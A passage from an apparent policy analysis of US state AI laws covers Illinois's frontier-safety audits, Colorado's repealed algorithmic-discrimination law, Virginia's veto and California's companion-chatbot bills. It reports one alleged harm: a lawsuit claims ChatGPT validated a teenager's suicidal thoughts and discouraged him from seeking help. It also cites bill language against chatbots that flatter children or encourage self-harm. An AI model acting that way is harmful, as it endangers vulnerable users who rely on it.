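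OpenAI backed this bill, and the sponsor described it as "an initiative of OpenAI". *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reported that Anthropic came out against it in April, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has helped legislators elsewhere write liability bills, told Munis that the approach was "pretty indefensible". The bill would have given developers near-total protection and required very little of them in return.

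Anthropic supported SB 3261 instead. Its sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, wanted developers to publish safety and child-protection plans and report incidents. Developers would also have been liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

In mid-May, after a month of bad publicity, OpenAI backed away from SB 3444. Caitlin Niedermeyer, who works on its global affairs team, told the Illinois Senate in writing that the company did not support the bill's "liability safe harbor". She said it had backed the bill as a step towards national standards and had been silent on that provision. This is hard to believe, because the liability shield was the main point of the bill and comes first in the official synopsis. In April a spokesperson had also defended the bill's approach in comments to Wired without any such reservation.

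The bill went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee on 22 May and got no further. Cunningham became a co-sponsor of SB 315, the bill that passed.

### Who agreed first, and to what

SB 315 started in 2025 as a bill about predatory loans, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). On 11 May, Edly-Allen filed an amendment that replaced the whole text with a frontier safety law. Using this bill saved time because it had already cleared its early stages in the Senate.

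On 13 May OpenAI's vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, declared the company's support for the bill, and a lobbyist for Anthropic told a Senate committee that Anthropic supported it too. The bill already included yearly outside audits at that point, according to *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026), so both companies endorsed the audits before any public amendment had softened them.

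But they had been negotiating in private before the text appeared. Edly-Allen told Moore that she had switched from her earlier bill because of "recommendations and red lines" from those talks. The switch removed liability for harm to children. Moore does not name who set the red lines, but Anthropic is an unlikely candidate because it had backed the child-safety provisions.

More changes between 19 and 21 May set out who could act as an auditor and how to protect trade secrets, stated that the law created no civil liability, and moved the main deadline from 2027 to 2028. They also added duties, including new topics for the safety plans, disclosure statements and fees. Schweikert (2026), in *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, lists the state's emergency agency, the campaign group Secure AI, Anthropic and Senate Republicans among those who had asked for changes, but does not say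 which changes each wanted. So the companies had some influence on the details, but legislators did not gut a provision and then win the industry's support.

The Senate passed the bill on 21 May by 52 votes to 5, and the House passed it six days later by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). John Curran, the Senate's Republican leader, had complained on 13 May that his next-door neighbour could qualify as an auditor, but he became a co-sponsor after the amendments. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July with Anthropic's representatives present.

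### The companies and their trade associations

Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, the industry's trade associations opposed the bill. TechNet, which represents technology executives, told senators that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress argued that certified auditors and agreed methods did not exist yet.

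Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, said audits would be an "expensive requirement" for firms with few or no lawyers. The audits apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which excludes nearly every start-up. Kudon answered that $500 million is "not that much money" in a fast-growing industry. He also thought the law's definitions could cover small companies that adapt other firms' models.

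Perlo (2026), in *Illinois passes landmark legislation requiring AI safety audits*, reported that Google, xAI and Meta did not immediately reply when NBC News asked for comment. Google and Meta belong to the Computer & Communications Industry Association and may have been content to let it object for them, or they may not have cared much. A company can gain goodwill by publicly supporting a bill it likes, but it has good reason to let an association object to one it dislikes. An association's opposition therefore shows that some members object, but not which ones or how many.

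The split helped the bill's supporters, as Culpepper's account of divided industries would predict. Opponents have a harder time convincing legislators that audits are unworkable when two of the companies that would be audited have just endorsed them.

### What Illinois enacted

The Illinois law uses California's definitions of a frontier model and a catastrophic risk. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new model, and run a channel for employees to report dangers anonymously (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Only the attorney general can sue to enforce these duties.

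| | RAISE Act, June 2025 | RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | developers that spent over $100 million on training compute | frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | same as amended RAISE Act |
| Unreasonably risky models | no release | no ban | no ban |
| Incident reports | 72 hours, broad definition | 72 hours, narrow definition | 72 hours, narrow definition |
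| Outside audits | none | none | every year from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | none | none | yes |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start | 90 days after signature | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |

The auditor must be technically competent in the safety of frontier models. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor's report must explain any departure from the law and recommend improvements, and the developer must publish a summary within 30 days.

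The audit checks whether a company has followed the law and its own framework, but not whether the framework is any good. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that a company could do everything in its plan, pass its audit and still release something dangerous. Vague promises are also hard to audit. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights gives the example of a company that says it "may" consult outside experts, which it can't really fail to do. The law may even encourage vaguer plans, since an auditor can more easily catch a company breaking a precise commitment.

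Even so, the audit is worth having. Without one, the state would mostly have to take a developer's word that it had followed its plan, unless an employee spoke up or something went wrong.

### Why a company might accept audits

The simplest explanation is that the audits cost these companies little. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish safety frameworks, and both accepted some outside testing when they signed the EU's code of practice. On the day the Illinois House passed the bill, OpenAI released a new governance framework designed to match all three states' laws. If low cost is the reason, it should turn out that the companies commissioned similar audits before 2026 and that their internal estimates show modest costs.

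OpenAI also wants state laws to match. Lehane calls the plan "reverse federalism", meaning that large states copy one another until they have in effect set a national standard. In July, Lehane's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) listed three core elements that states should share: published safety frameworks with risk assessments, independent audits, and incident reports. He warned that adding more risked "policy creep". O'Leary wrote in the Daily Herald's *Illinois is showing the nation how to govern AI* that Congress and the White House should follow the Illinois playbook. If OpenAI mainly wants uniform laws, it would probably oppose a fourth state that tried to go further than Illinois. If it cares only about getting a federal law, it would probably drop the audits as soon as Congress offered a law without them.

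Reputation probably mattered too, at least to OpenAI, which endorsed SB 315 about a month after the bad publicity over SB 3444. Calvin said he would have expected OpenAI to lobby for an Illinois law without audits, and that its support looked like a "deliberate reset" after earlier tactics had failed. Lehane said government rules give the public confidence in AI. If reputation was the main motive, OpenAI's private letters and requests for amendments should show less support for audits than its press statements do.

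The audits seem a poor way to burden competitors, because start-ups are exempt and the rivals that must pay include Google and Meta, which can easily afford it. Smaller developers above the threshold would bear a heavier burden relative to their size. If an audit cost $5 million a year, that would be 1 per cent of revenue for a developer just above the threshold and 0.01 per cent for one with revenue of $50 billion. The bootlegger theory would look stronger if OpenAI or Anthropic had asked for a lower threshold, but there is no sign that either did.

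Some people at these companies may simply think that somebody should check their work. This motive is more plausible for Anthropic, which opposed the liability shield early and backed child-safety duties that went beyond the California model, though those positions also helped its brand. Support for a costlier rule, such as an audit that could delay a profitable model, would be stronger evidence. It would be hard to dismiss as public relations if the company kept supporting the rule after its rivals had persuaded legislators to drop it.

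The motives that best fit the evidence on OpenAI so far are a desire for uniform rules and concern for its reputation. For Anthropic, conviction and self-interest are harder to separate, partly because the company has built its business on being seen as the careful one.

### How one state's law becomes another's limit

Once one state has passed a law, others can pass similar ones more easily. The first state's legislators have settled the definitions and its governor has signed the text, so a sponsor in another state can copy the law and tell doubtful colleagues that companies have begun to comply with it. When the laws match, developers can use one compliance programme in several states. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the definitions, requirements and enforcement in the three state laws as nearly identical.

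Lawmakers estimate that the three states have about 20 per cent of America's population but 40 per cent of its AI market. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* uses SB 315 to argue that opponents of federal rules have hurt their own cause by leaving regulation to the states.

A template sets a minimum when legislators start from it and add to it, as they did in Illinois. The state took its 72-hour deadline, $3 million penalty, disclosure statements and fees from New York's version, then added audits. Bores had said that New York's deal proved SB 53 was "not the ceiling", and the Illinois law is further evidence that he was right.

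An existing state law works as a ceiling when a bill elsewhere starts out stronger. Hochul could answer the RAISE Act with a law that another Democratic governor had just signed, which looked much more reasonable than a plain veto. Kudon tried the same argument in Illinois, saying that audits broke the principle of three states with one framework. The argument failed, probably because the largest developers had already accepted audits and no governor was demanding their removal.

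OpenAI took its strategy from data privacy, where the technology industry got near-identical laws through many statehouses while Congress failed to pass one. Privacy advocates saw those laws as giveaways to the industry, mainly because people could not sue over violations. The three AI laws also give ordinary people no right to sue developers for breaking their safety duties, and none bans an unreasonably risky release. The states have made developers disclose more and do it faster, and Illinois has added an outside check, but they have not revived the duty of care in SB 1047.

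We can only partly tell from New York and Illinois whether the governor or the companies decided the outcome in California. In New York, Hochul faced much the same companies as Newsom and wanted almost the same law. Company influence could explain that, but so could both governors' worry about losing AI business. In Illinois, Pritzker signed a stricter law, but OpenAI had changed its position by then, so either the change of governor or the change in the companies' stance could explain the result. Public worry had also grown after Anthropic said that its Mythos model was too dangerous to release to the public.

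A bill for stronger audits would be more informative. Wisor wants outside evaluators to judge how dangerous a model is and whether it is ready for release. Lehane has written that states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. If a state passes Wisor's version over OpenAI's objection, it will show that states can enact stricter safety rules than the lobbyists thought.

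## Colorado and Virginia: rules on algorithmic discrimination repealed and vetoed

California, New York and Illinois wrote safety rules for a handful of AI developers. In May 2024 Colorado passed a much broader law, meant to prevent unlawful discrimination when software helps decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. It covered both the organisations that use such software and the companies that make it. In May 2026, before enforcing any of it, the state replaced it with a weaker law. Virginia's legislature passed a milder bill in February 2025, but the governor vetoed it.

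### How the law would have applied to a lender

A lender cannot legally refuse someone a loan because of race or sex, whether or not it uses AI. But a scoring system that never sees an applicant's race can still rely on a postcode or job history closely linked to race, and the lender and the applicant may not notice. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) called this "algorithmic discrimination" if it led to unlawful differences in how people were treated or affected. The law applied when software was a "substantial factor" in an important decision.

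Suppose a software company sells a credit-scoring model to an online lender with 200 employees. The lender approves 600 of 1,000 white applicants and 400 of 1,000 Black applicants. The gap is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove discrimination, because the two groups' incomes and debts may differ.

The 2024 law would have required the software company, as the developer, to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination. The company would also have had to tell the lender what kind of data the model was trained on and how it had tested the model for bias. If the company learned that the model had probably caused discrimination, it would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general and every lender it knew was using the model.

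As the deployer, the lender would have had its own duty of reasonable care. It would have had to run a risk-management programme and, at least once a year, assess the system's impact and check that it wasn't discriminating. It would also have had to tell applicants that software would help decide, and give anyone it refused the main reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and a way to appeal, to a human if technically feasible. If the lender discovered discrimination, it too would have had to report it to the attorney general.

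### From signature to replacement

Colorado's bill passed the legislature in four weeks, according to FastDemocracy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Governor Jared Polis signed it on 17 May 2024, but complained of a "complex compliance regime" and asked for changes. He soon formed a working group to propose them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

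Technology firms, local businesses, hospitals and schools pressed for lighter duties. Consumer, labour and civil-rights groups defended the law and later helped negotiate its successor. Polis strongly favoured less regulation. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the privacy campaign group EPIC, notes that he publicly supported a proposed ten-year federal moratorium on state AI rules. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, opposed the moratorium.

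Attempts to amend the law failed in the 2025 regular session. Polis called a special session that August, partly to try again, but legislators could agree only to delay the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026 (Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026)).

On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's xAI sued Weiser in federal court. It argued that the law was vague, burdened interstate commerce and violated free speech by making developers "embed the state's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems" (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *Elon Musk's xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law*, 2026). xAI was a slightly odd plaintiff because the law excluded general chatbots that had a policy against discriminatory or harmful content, unless someone used them to make an important decision about a person.

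The federal government moved to join the case on 24 April, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The Justice Department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional differences between groups and by exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. The intervention followed a December 2025 executive order against state AI laws.

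Weiser and xAI filed a joint motion, and on 27 April the court ordered Weiser not to enforce the law for now. The order also covers any replacement passed in the same session. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) calls it a temporary restraining order, but Weiser had not opposed it, so the term makes it sound more like a defeat for the state than it was.

Four days later legislators introduced SB 26-189. FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) shows that both chambers had passed it by 9 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May. Its lead sponsor, Senate majority leader Robert Rodriguez, had also sponsored the 2024 law. He said of the earlier version in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026), "I was maybe a little bit ahead of my time".

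Polis had wanted changes for two years, so the lawsuit can't have started the retreat, but it did weaken the law's defenders in the final negotiations. In 2025 they could refuse a bad deal and expect the original law to start on schedule. After 27 April, refusing a deal would have left them with a law that nobody could enforce. The suit may also have affected the content of the new law, which drops the duty to prevent discrimination that xAI and the Justice Department had attacked.

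### What the new law kept

| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | developer and deployer | neither |
| Developer's documents for deployers | uses, training data, limits, bias testing | uses, training data, limits, instructions |
| Public statement on managing bias | developer and deployer | neither |
| Deployer's risk programme | required | none |
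| Deployer's impact assessment | at least yearly | none |
| Notice before a decision | normally sent to the person | a prominent link or posting is enough |
| After a refusal | main reasons, software's role, data used | description of the decision and software's role; data details on request |
| Correction of wrong data | yes | yes |
| Human review | if technically feasible | if commercially reasonable |
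| Report discrimination to attorney general | within 90 days | none |
| Deployers with under 50 staff | exempt from several duties if they met conditions | no exemption for size |

The 2026 law largely drops the requirement to look for patterns of discrimination. In the lending example, the gap between 60 and 40 per cent appears only when someone compares groups of applicants. The 2024 law required the lender to check for discrimination every year. Under the 2026 law, a woman who is refused a loan can correct her data and ask a person to reconsider, but if her data are accurate, she has no way of knowing that similar white applicants did better.

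Colorado's new law seems to be a retreat from AI regulation overall, because no company has to measure outcomes across all its applicants. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) argues instead that the law moves the focus from the technology to its real-world outcomes. The law does make some individual rights more concrete. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires the human reviewer to have training and the power to overrule the software, and not to simply default to its output. It also voids contract terms that would make one company pay for another's discrimination.

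The exemptions suggest which deployers had influence. Healthcare providers and health insurers covered by federal privacy law are exempt from most of the duties, except when they hire people or decide who gets financial assistance. Schools can rely on their existing procedures for student records. A lender can add the information Colorado requires to the notice that federal credit law already requires. Holland & Knight (2026) describes these accommodations as absent or underdeveloped in the earlier law. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 to carry out the new law, assuming it would need two-fifths of an extra full-time employee.

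### Virginia's milder bill

Delegate Michelle Maldonado's HB 2094 followed Colorado's model. It would have required developers and deployers to guard against discrimination from July 2026, with penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation (Faegre Drinker's *Virginia Legislature Passes High-Risk AI Regulation Bill* (2025)). Davis Polk's *Virginia Governor Vetoes AI Bill Targeting Algorithmic Discrimination* reports that people saw the bill as friendlier to business than Colorado's law.

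Virginia's bill on high-risk AI barely passed, with majorities far too small to override a veto. The House of Delegates approved it by 51 votes to 47 and the Senate by 21 to 19, and the House accepted the Senate's changes by 52 to 46, according to FastDemocracy's *High-risk artificial intelligence; definitions, development, deployment, and use, civil penalties* (2025).

On the day of the Senate vote, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) asked Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, to veto the bill. It argued that nobody had checked whether existing law already covered the harms, and that the bill gave small businesses no explicit relief. The Chamber's research had found that 98 per cent of small businesses used tools that were AI-enabled in some way.

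Youngkin vetoed the bill on 24 March 2025. In his veto message (Office of the Governor of Virginia, *Governor's Veto*, 2025), he made both of the Chamber's points and added that a "rigid framework" would not suit a fast-moving industry. He also said the state would lose jobs and investment under the bill. The overlap doesn't prove that the Chamber persuaded him, because a pro-business governor could easily have reached the same view alone.

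He could also have sent the bill back with amendments, as IAPP's *Virginia Legislature passes AI bill, but unclear if governor will sign it* explained before the veto. An exemption for small firms would have addressed one of his main complaints. He didn't propose one, which suggests that he objected more to having such a law at all than to its wording.

People who wanted protection from biased software were divided over Virginia's bill. *Victory in Virginia*, published by a campaign group, looked forward to the governor's signature. EPIC was pleased by the veto, and its *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025) said the bill had too many loopholes to protect anyone.

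A Democrat, Abigail Spanberger, became governor in January 2026, and Maldonado had planned a narrower version of the bill for that year (Fisher Phillips' *Virginia Lawmaker Reveals Plan to Regulate AI in Healthcare*). But legislators dropped most of that session's AI bills or postponed them to 2027, according to VPM News' *Most artificial intelligence legislation in Virginia was tabled until 2027* (2026). Many feared that the federal government would withhold broadband money, of which Virginia was due nearly $1.5 billion. Cliff Hayes, who chaired the House technology committee and had voted for HB 2094 in 2025, said no AI bill could advance if it clashed with the president's executive order.

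### Bad drafting or successful lobbying?

Colorado arguably wrote its first law badly. Software could count as a "substantial factor" if it assisted in a decision and could change the outcome, so even a simple tool that sorts job applications by keyword might have qualified. "Reasonable care" was also vague, although a company that followed the law's detailed duties could presume it had met the standard.

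The reporting duty had a more serious flaw. Because the law defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful, a lender that reported it would come close to admitting that it had broken the law, which gave companies a reason to test as little as they could. Many companies also had to follow older discrimination laws and send notices under other statutes. Even the governor who signed the law and the senator who sponsored it agreed that it needed changes.

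Colorado's legislators could have defined the vague terms and protected companies that reported problems in good faith. Instead they removed the duty of care, the impact assessments, the risk programmes and the reports. Hochul had done much the same to New York's RAISE Act. Colorado's 2024 law had already made concessions to business by reducing the duties of small deployers, offering a defence to companies that found and fixed their own violations, and giving ordinary people no right to sue.

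Business groups kept asking for changes after they had won most of what they wanted. In October 2026 groups from technology, banking and other industries urged Weiser to revise his draft rules for the new law, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Business groups also opposed Virginia's bill, which was less strict than Colorado's law.

I think the way the law was drafted explains fairly well why Colorado reopened it, while lobbying better explains which parts were removed. The evidence about lobbying is indirect. BSA, a software trade association, marked up the law with its own edits in December 2024 (BSA's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024)), but other groups and the governor also wanted changes, and the final deal was negotiated. Nobody can check the predictions of heavy costs, because the 2024 duties never took effect.

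### Why rules for deployers make more enemies

Two hypothetical rules each cost $100 million a year. One costs ten AI developers based outside Colorado $10 million each. The other costs 5,000 Colorado organisations $20,000 each. Colorado's House has 65 members, so the second rule would affect about 77 organisations in the average district. Some would be schools and hospitals, which most legislators would hate to be seen harming.

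Olson's theory predicts that the 5,000 will lobby less, since few will hire a lobbyist to save $20,000. But most of them already pay dues to a chamber of commerce, a hospital association or a similar group, which can easily add one more bill to its work. European manufacturers and banks had the same advantage when the EU delayed its high-risk rules. The US Chamber of Commerce says it represents the interests of more than three million businesses, few of which will ever train a frontier model.

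A sponsor can reduce the opposition by exempting one group after another, but each exemption leaves more people unprotected. If hospitals are exempt, for example, patients lose most of the law's benefits. Exempting too many industries also turns the bill's natural supporters against it, as happened with EPIC in Virginia. Sponsors of frontier AI laws have an easier choice, because they can exempt thousands of small companies and still cover most of the riskiest models.

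The deployer rules do have one political advantage, which is that unions and civil-rights groups already speak for people who have lost a job or a home, while the future victims of an AI catastrophe have no such advocates. In Colorado, that advantage was enough to pass a law and block amendments for a year, but not to get the law enforced.

### The gap between signing and enforcement

Because Colorado's law was signed more than 20 months before it was first due to take effect, its supporters did not gain the advantage they normally have once a law is in force. Companies had little reason to spend money on compliance during that time, so repeal would waste little of their work. No applicant had yet won a loan on appeal, so nobody stood to lose a benefit they had already used. Supporters had no results to set against the costs, which opponents could describe in detail.

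A delay is also easier to agree on than a repeal. Defenders could accept the August 2025 postponement and still believe the law was safe. But the postponement gave opponents another legislative session, during which xAI filed its suit. The 2024 law counts as a win for strict regulation only if success is measured by laws signed rather than rules enforced.

The 2024 law's duties seem to have been formally in force since 30 June 2026, because the replacement takes effect only on 1 January 2027. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* (2026) reports that Weiser had confirmed he would not enforce them that summer. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes the 2024 law as "never implemented".

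The new law faces some of the same pressure before it takes effect. Weiser published draft rules on 6 October 2026 and held a hearing on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that companies get at least twelve months after the final rules appear. EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules. Weiser had kept the January date but said he would focus on "egregious and intentional violations". His last term ends that month, and his successor need not follow the same policy.

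xAI's lawsuit was also still going in October, with enforcement suspended, as Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported. Under the April order, the attorney general may not pursue any violation that happens before the judge rules on xAI's request to block the law, or in the 14 days after that ruling. If the order still stands in January, a lender could ignore the new law on its first day and never face a state penalty under it for doing so.

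## California's 2025 vetoes on children's chatbots and workplace AI

On 13 October 2025 Governor Newsom vetoed two AI bills that had strong backers outside the technology industry. AB 1064, which child-safety groups supported, would have kept many chatbots away from children. SB 7, which unions wanted, would have limited employers' use of software to discipline and fire people. In September 2026, with a few months left in office, he signed a successor to each.

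### A ban on chatbots that might do harm

AB 1064 covered companion chatbots, which simulate a lasting human relationship by remembering personal details, asking unprompted questions about the user's feelings and keeping up a conversation about the user's life. ChatGPT and other general chatbots counted if they behaved this way. The bill would have barred companies from offering such a bot to anyone under 18 unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of certain conduct. The California Legislature's official analysis, *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), lists that conduct as including encouraging self-harm or disordered eating, having sexual conversations, offering unsupervised therapy, and putting flattery ahead of facts or the child's safety. The attorney general could have enforced the ban, and families could have sued.

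Two lawsuits had drawn attention to the issue. The mother of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida who died by suicide, sued the company behind a chatbot he had grown attached to. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over his suicide, alleging that ChatGPT had validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from seeking help. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1064, told Lima-Strong that the outcry over such cases helped advance her bill (*Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*, 2025).

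The child advocacy group Common Sense Media sponsored the bill. Nearly 70 organisations had joined it in support by late September, according to the group's *AI Chatbot Bill on Gov. Newsom’s Desk Receives New Wave of Support* (2025), and Attorney General Rob Bonta also wanted Newsom to sign. The Senate passed the bill 31 to 6 and the Assembly 60 to 8. Both majorities were large enough to override a veto, but legislators let the veto stand, so the lopsided votes were a poor guide to how hard they would fight the governor for the bill.

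The California Chamber of Commerce and the main technology trade associations opposed AB 1064, and KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner* reports that OpenAI's lobbyists did too. In the first half of 2025, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress each reported spending nearly $200,000 on lobbying in California, while Common Sense reported about $94,000. The Daily Journal's *Tech lobbying surge may signal momentum for AI rules* reports that Google spent over $3 million for the full year and Meta nearly $5 million, and that both listed AB 1064 among their bills. All these figures cover many bills, so they don't show how much was spent to oppose AB 1064.

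In his veto message, Newsom wrote that the restrictions were so broad that they "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors using chatbots. The trade associations had made the same argument, and it had some merit, because no developer can show that a language model will never flatter a child. Opponents gave the example of a seven-year-old who asks ChatGPT whether Santa is real, since a kind answer would put the child's beliefs ahead of factual accuracy. A cautious company might well have shut out everyone under 18. But legislators could have solved this by requiring reasonable precautions instead of near-certainty. Newsom promised to work with them on a new bill in 2026.

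### The weaker bill on the governor's desk

On the same day, Newsom signed SB 243, a companion-chatbot bill by Senator Steve Padilla. It requires companies to have a procedure for conversations about suicide, including referrals to crisis lines, and to report on it to the state. Companies must also tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person could be misled. Users known to be minors also get reminders to take a break and some protection from sexual content. SB 243 lets companies offer children a risky product that AB 1064 would have kept from them, as long as it comes with warnings and a safety procedure. People harmed by a violation can sue, but companies can meet the law's light duties fairly easily.

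An early, stronger version of Padilla's bill required regular audits by independent third parties and banned reward systems that encourage addictive use. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) notes that the Assembly's amendments "significantly narrow" the requirements. The amendments replaced the audits with self-reporting, exempted video games and smart speakers, and limited the reminders every three hours to users known to be minors.

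Common Sense Media, the Tech Oversight Project and California's branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics withdrew their support for SB 243 shortly before the final votes. The paediatricians feared that the bill would "mislead parents" into thinking their children were safe and set a weak precedent for other states. The Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress came to support SB 243 as an alternative to AB 1064, while TechNet still opposed both bills. SB 243 still passed the Senate by 33 to 3 and the Assembly by 59 to 1, according to Padilla's office. Megan Garcia, Setzer's mother, had testified for the bill and welcomed the signing, so campaigners for children were divided over it.

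Two people told Lima-Strong that the governor's office had helped shape the late amendments. Padilla argued in his defence that a bill protects nobody until a governor signs it. He and Bauer-Kahan had supported each other's bills, and Newsom could have signed both. But the weaker bill made it easier for Newsom to veto the stronger one, because he could cite SB 243 in his veto message as proof that he had acted.

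### SB 7 and the right to a human boss

SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire someone. Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025) adds that employers could not have used such software to punish workers for unionising or to infer their religion. Employers would have had to tell employees and job applicants in writing that they used it, and workers could have seen the data behind a decision. The labour commissioner and public prosecutors would have enforced the rules.

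Like Colorado's law, SB 7 would have put duties on employers in every industry, so unions faced a much wider group of opponents than the AI companies. The bill cleared the legislature on 12 September 2025. Newsom said he shared the concern about unregulated software but, as quoted by HR Dive, objected to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". A café that uses software to plan shifts might have had to send notices. According to Mintz's *Newsom Nixes No Robo Bosses Act* (2025), he also called the limits on employers too broad and said that forthcoming rules from the state's privacy agency already addressed some of the same issues.

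Governor Newsom's complaint about notices was reasonable, but it doesn't explain why he rejected the ban on fully automated firing. He could have asked for a narrower bill on that point, and a year later he signed one.

### How a ballot measure changes the bargain

Californians can pass a law by direct vote, without the legislature or the governor. After the veto, Common Sense Media prepared a ballot measure with new bans on children using certain AI systems. OpenAI prepared a rival measure that largely repeated existing law. Under the terms of both, the one with more "yes" votes would prevail, according to CalMatters (2026).

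In Tsebelis's terms, a ballot measure bypasses two veto players, the legislature and the governor. It also changes the expected cost to a company of blocking a bill. Suppose a strict measure would cost a company $100 million and a compromise bill $40 million. If the measure has a 50 per cent chance of passing, blocking the bill has an expected cost of $50 million, so the company does better to accept the bill. If a rival measure cuts that chance to 30 per cent, the expected cost falls to $30 million and the company does better to block the bill. Sponsors can also withdraw a measure before it reaches the ballot in exchange for a bill.

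On 9 January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It would have required companies to estimate users' ages, provide parental controls, avoid simulated romance with children and stop targeting them with advertising, according to Common Sense Media (2026). Ballotpedia's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media announce joint California ballot initiative* adds that independent auditors would have reported to the attorney general. OpenAI thus accepted outside audits for children's safety four months before it endorsed them in Illinois.

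Some advocates told LAist that OpenAI compromised because it feared a ban. Another theory was that OpenAI wanted to lock in the rules, because legislators would need a two-thirds vote to change a voter-approved measure. A ballot measure can therefore also help a company that expects stricter bills later. More than two dozen groups, including Encode and EPIC, asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure. They objected that it defined harm too narrowly and restricted families' ability to sue, according to Decrypt.

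The campaign needed 546,651 valid signatures, but legislation replaced the joint measure. By mid-April business groups were already writing about the ballot proposals in the past tense. The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) opposed Padilla's new bill unless it was amended, but called it "an important step in the right direction". It also praised the legislature as a place where, unlike on the ballot, "all stakeholders can have a seat at the table". This is good evidence that the threat of a public vote had worked, at least on the Chamber, which now preferred to bargain over a bill.

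### Adam's Law

SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, brought Padilla and Bauer-Kahan together on one bill. Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, and most of its duties begin in July 2027. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), goes well beyond SB 243.

| | AB 1064, vetoed 2025 | SB 243, signed 2025 | SB 1119, signed 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful conduct towards children | bot must not be foreseeably capable of it | suicide procedure; some limits on sexual content | reasonable measures to prevent a longer list |
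| Time limits | none | reminders to take a break | one hour per session and two per day, unless a parent changes them |
| Risk assessment before release | none | none | required |
| Outside audits | none | none | by 2029, then every two years |
| Final votes | Senate 31–6, Assembly 60–8 | Senate 33–3, Assembly 59–1 | Senate 39–0, Assembly 64–4 |

To answer Newsom's objection, the sponsors dropped the requirement that a company prove its chatbot can't misbehave. It now has to prove only that it took reasonable measures (first row). In return, the sponsors got several duties that AB 1064 lacked. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A negligent violation that affected 10,000 children could cost $50 million, while SB 53 caps its penalty for frontier developers at $1 million per violation.

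The sponsors also made some concessions. An April version required annual audits, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)*. The final law also exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue from audits until 2032. A child can sue only over actual harm. Emotional harm must amount to serious distress, and financial harm must exceed $1,000.

Legislators narrowed the right to sue on 28 August, three days before the Assembly vote, and OpenAI's letter supporting the bill has the same date. The change may have secured OpenAI's support, but the company had accepted many of the bill's other duties in January, when it needed a deal with Common Sense. In the week of the amendment, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to speak to Newsom, according to a Politico report summarised in Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*. A person familiar with the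 matter denied that they spoke directly, and nobody has established whether Altman influenced the amendment.

### What unions got from an election

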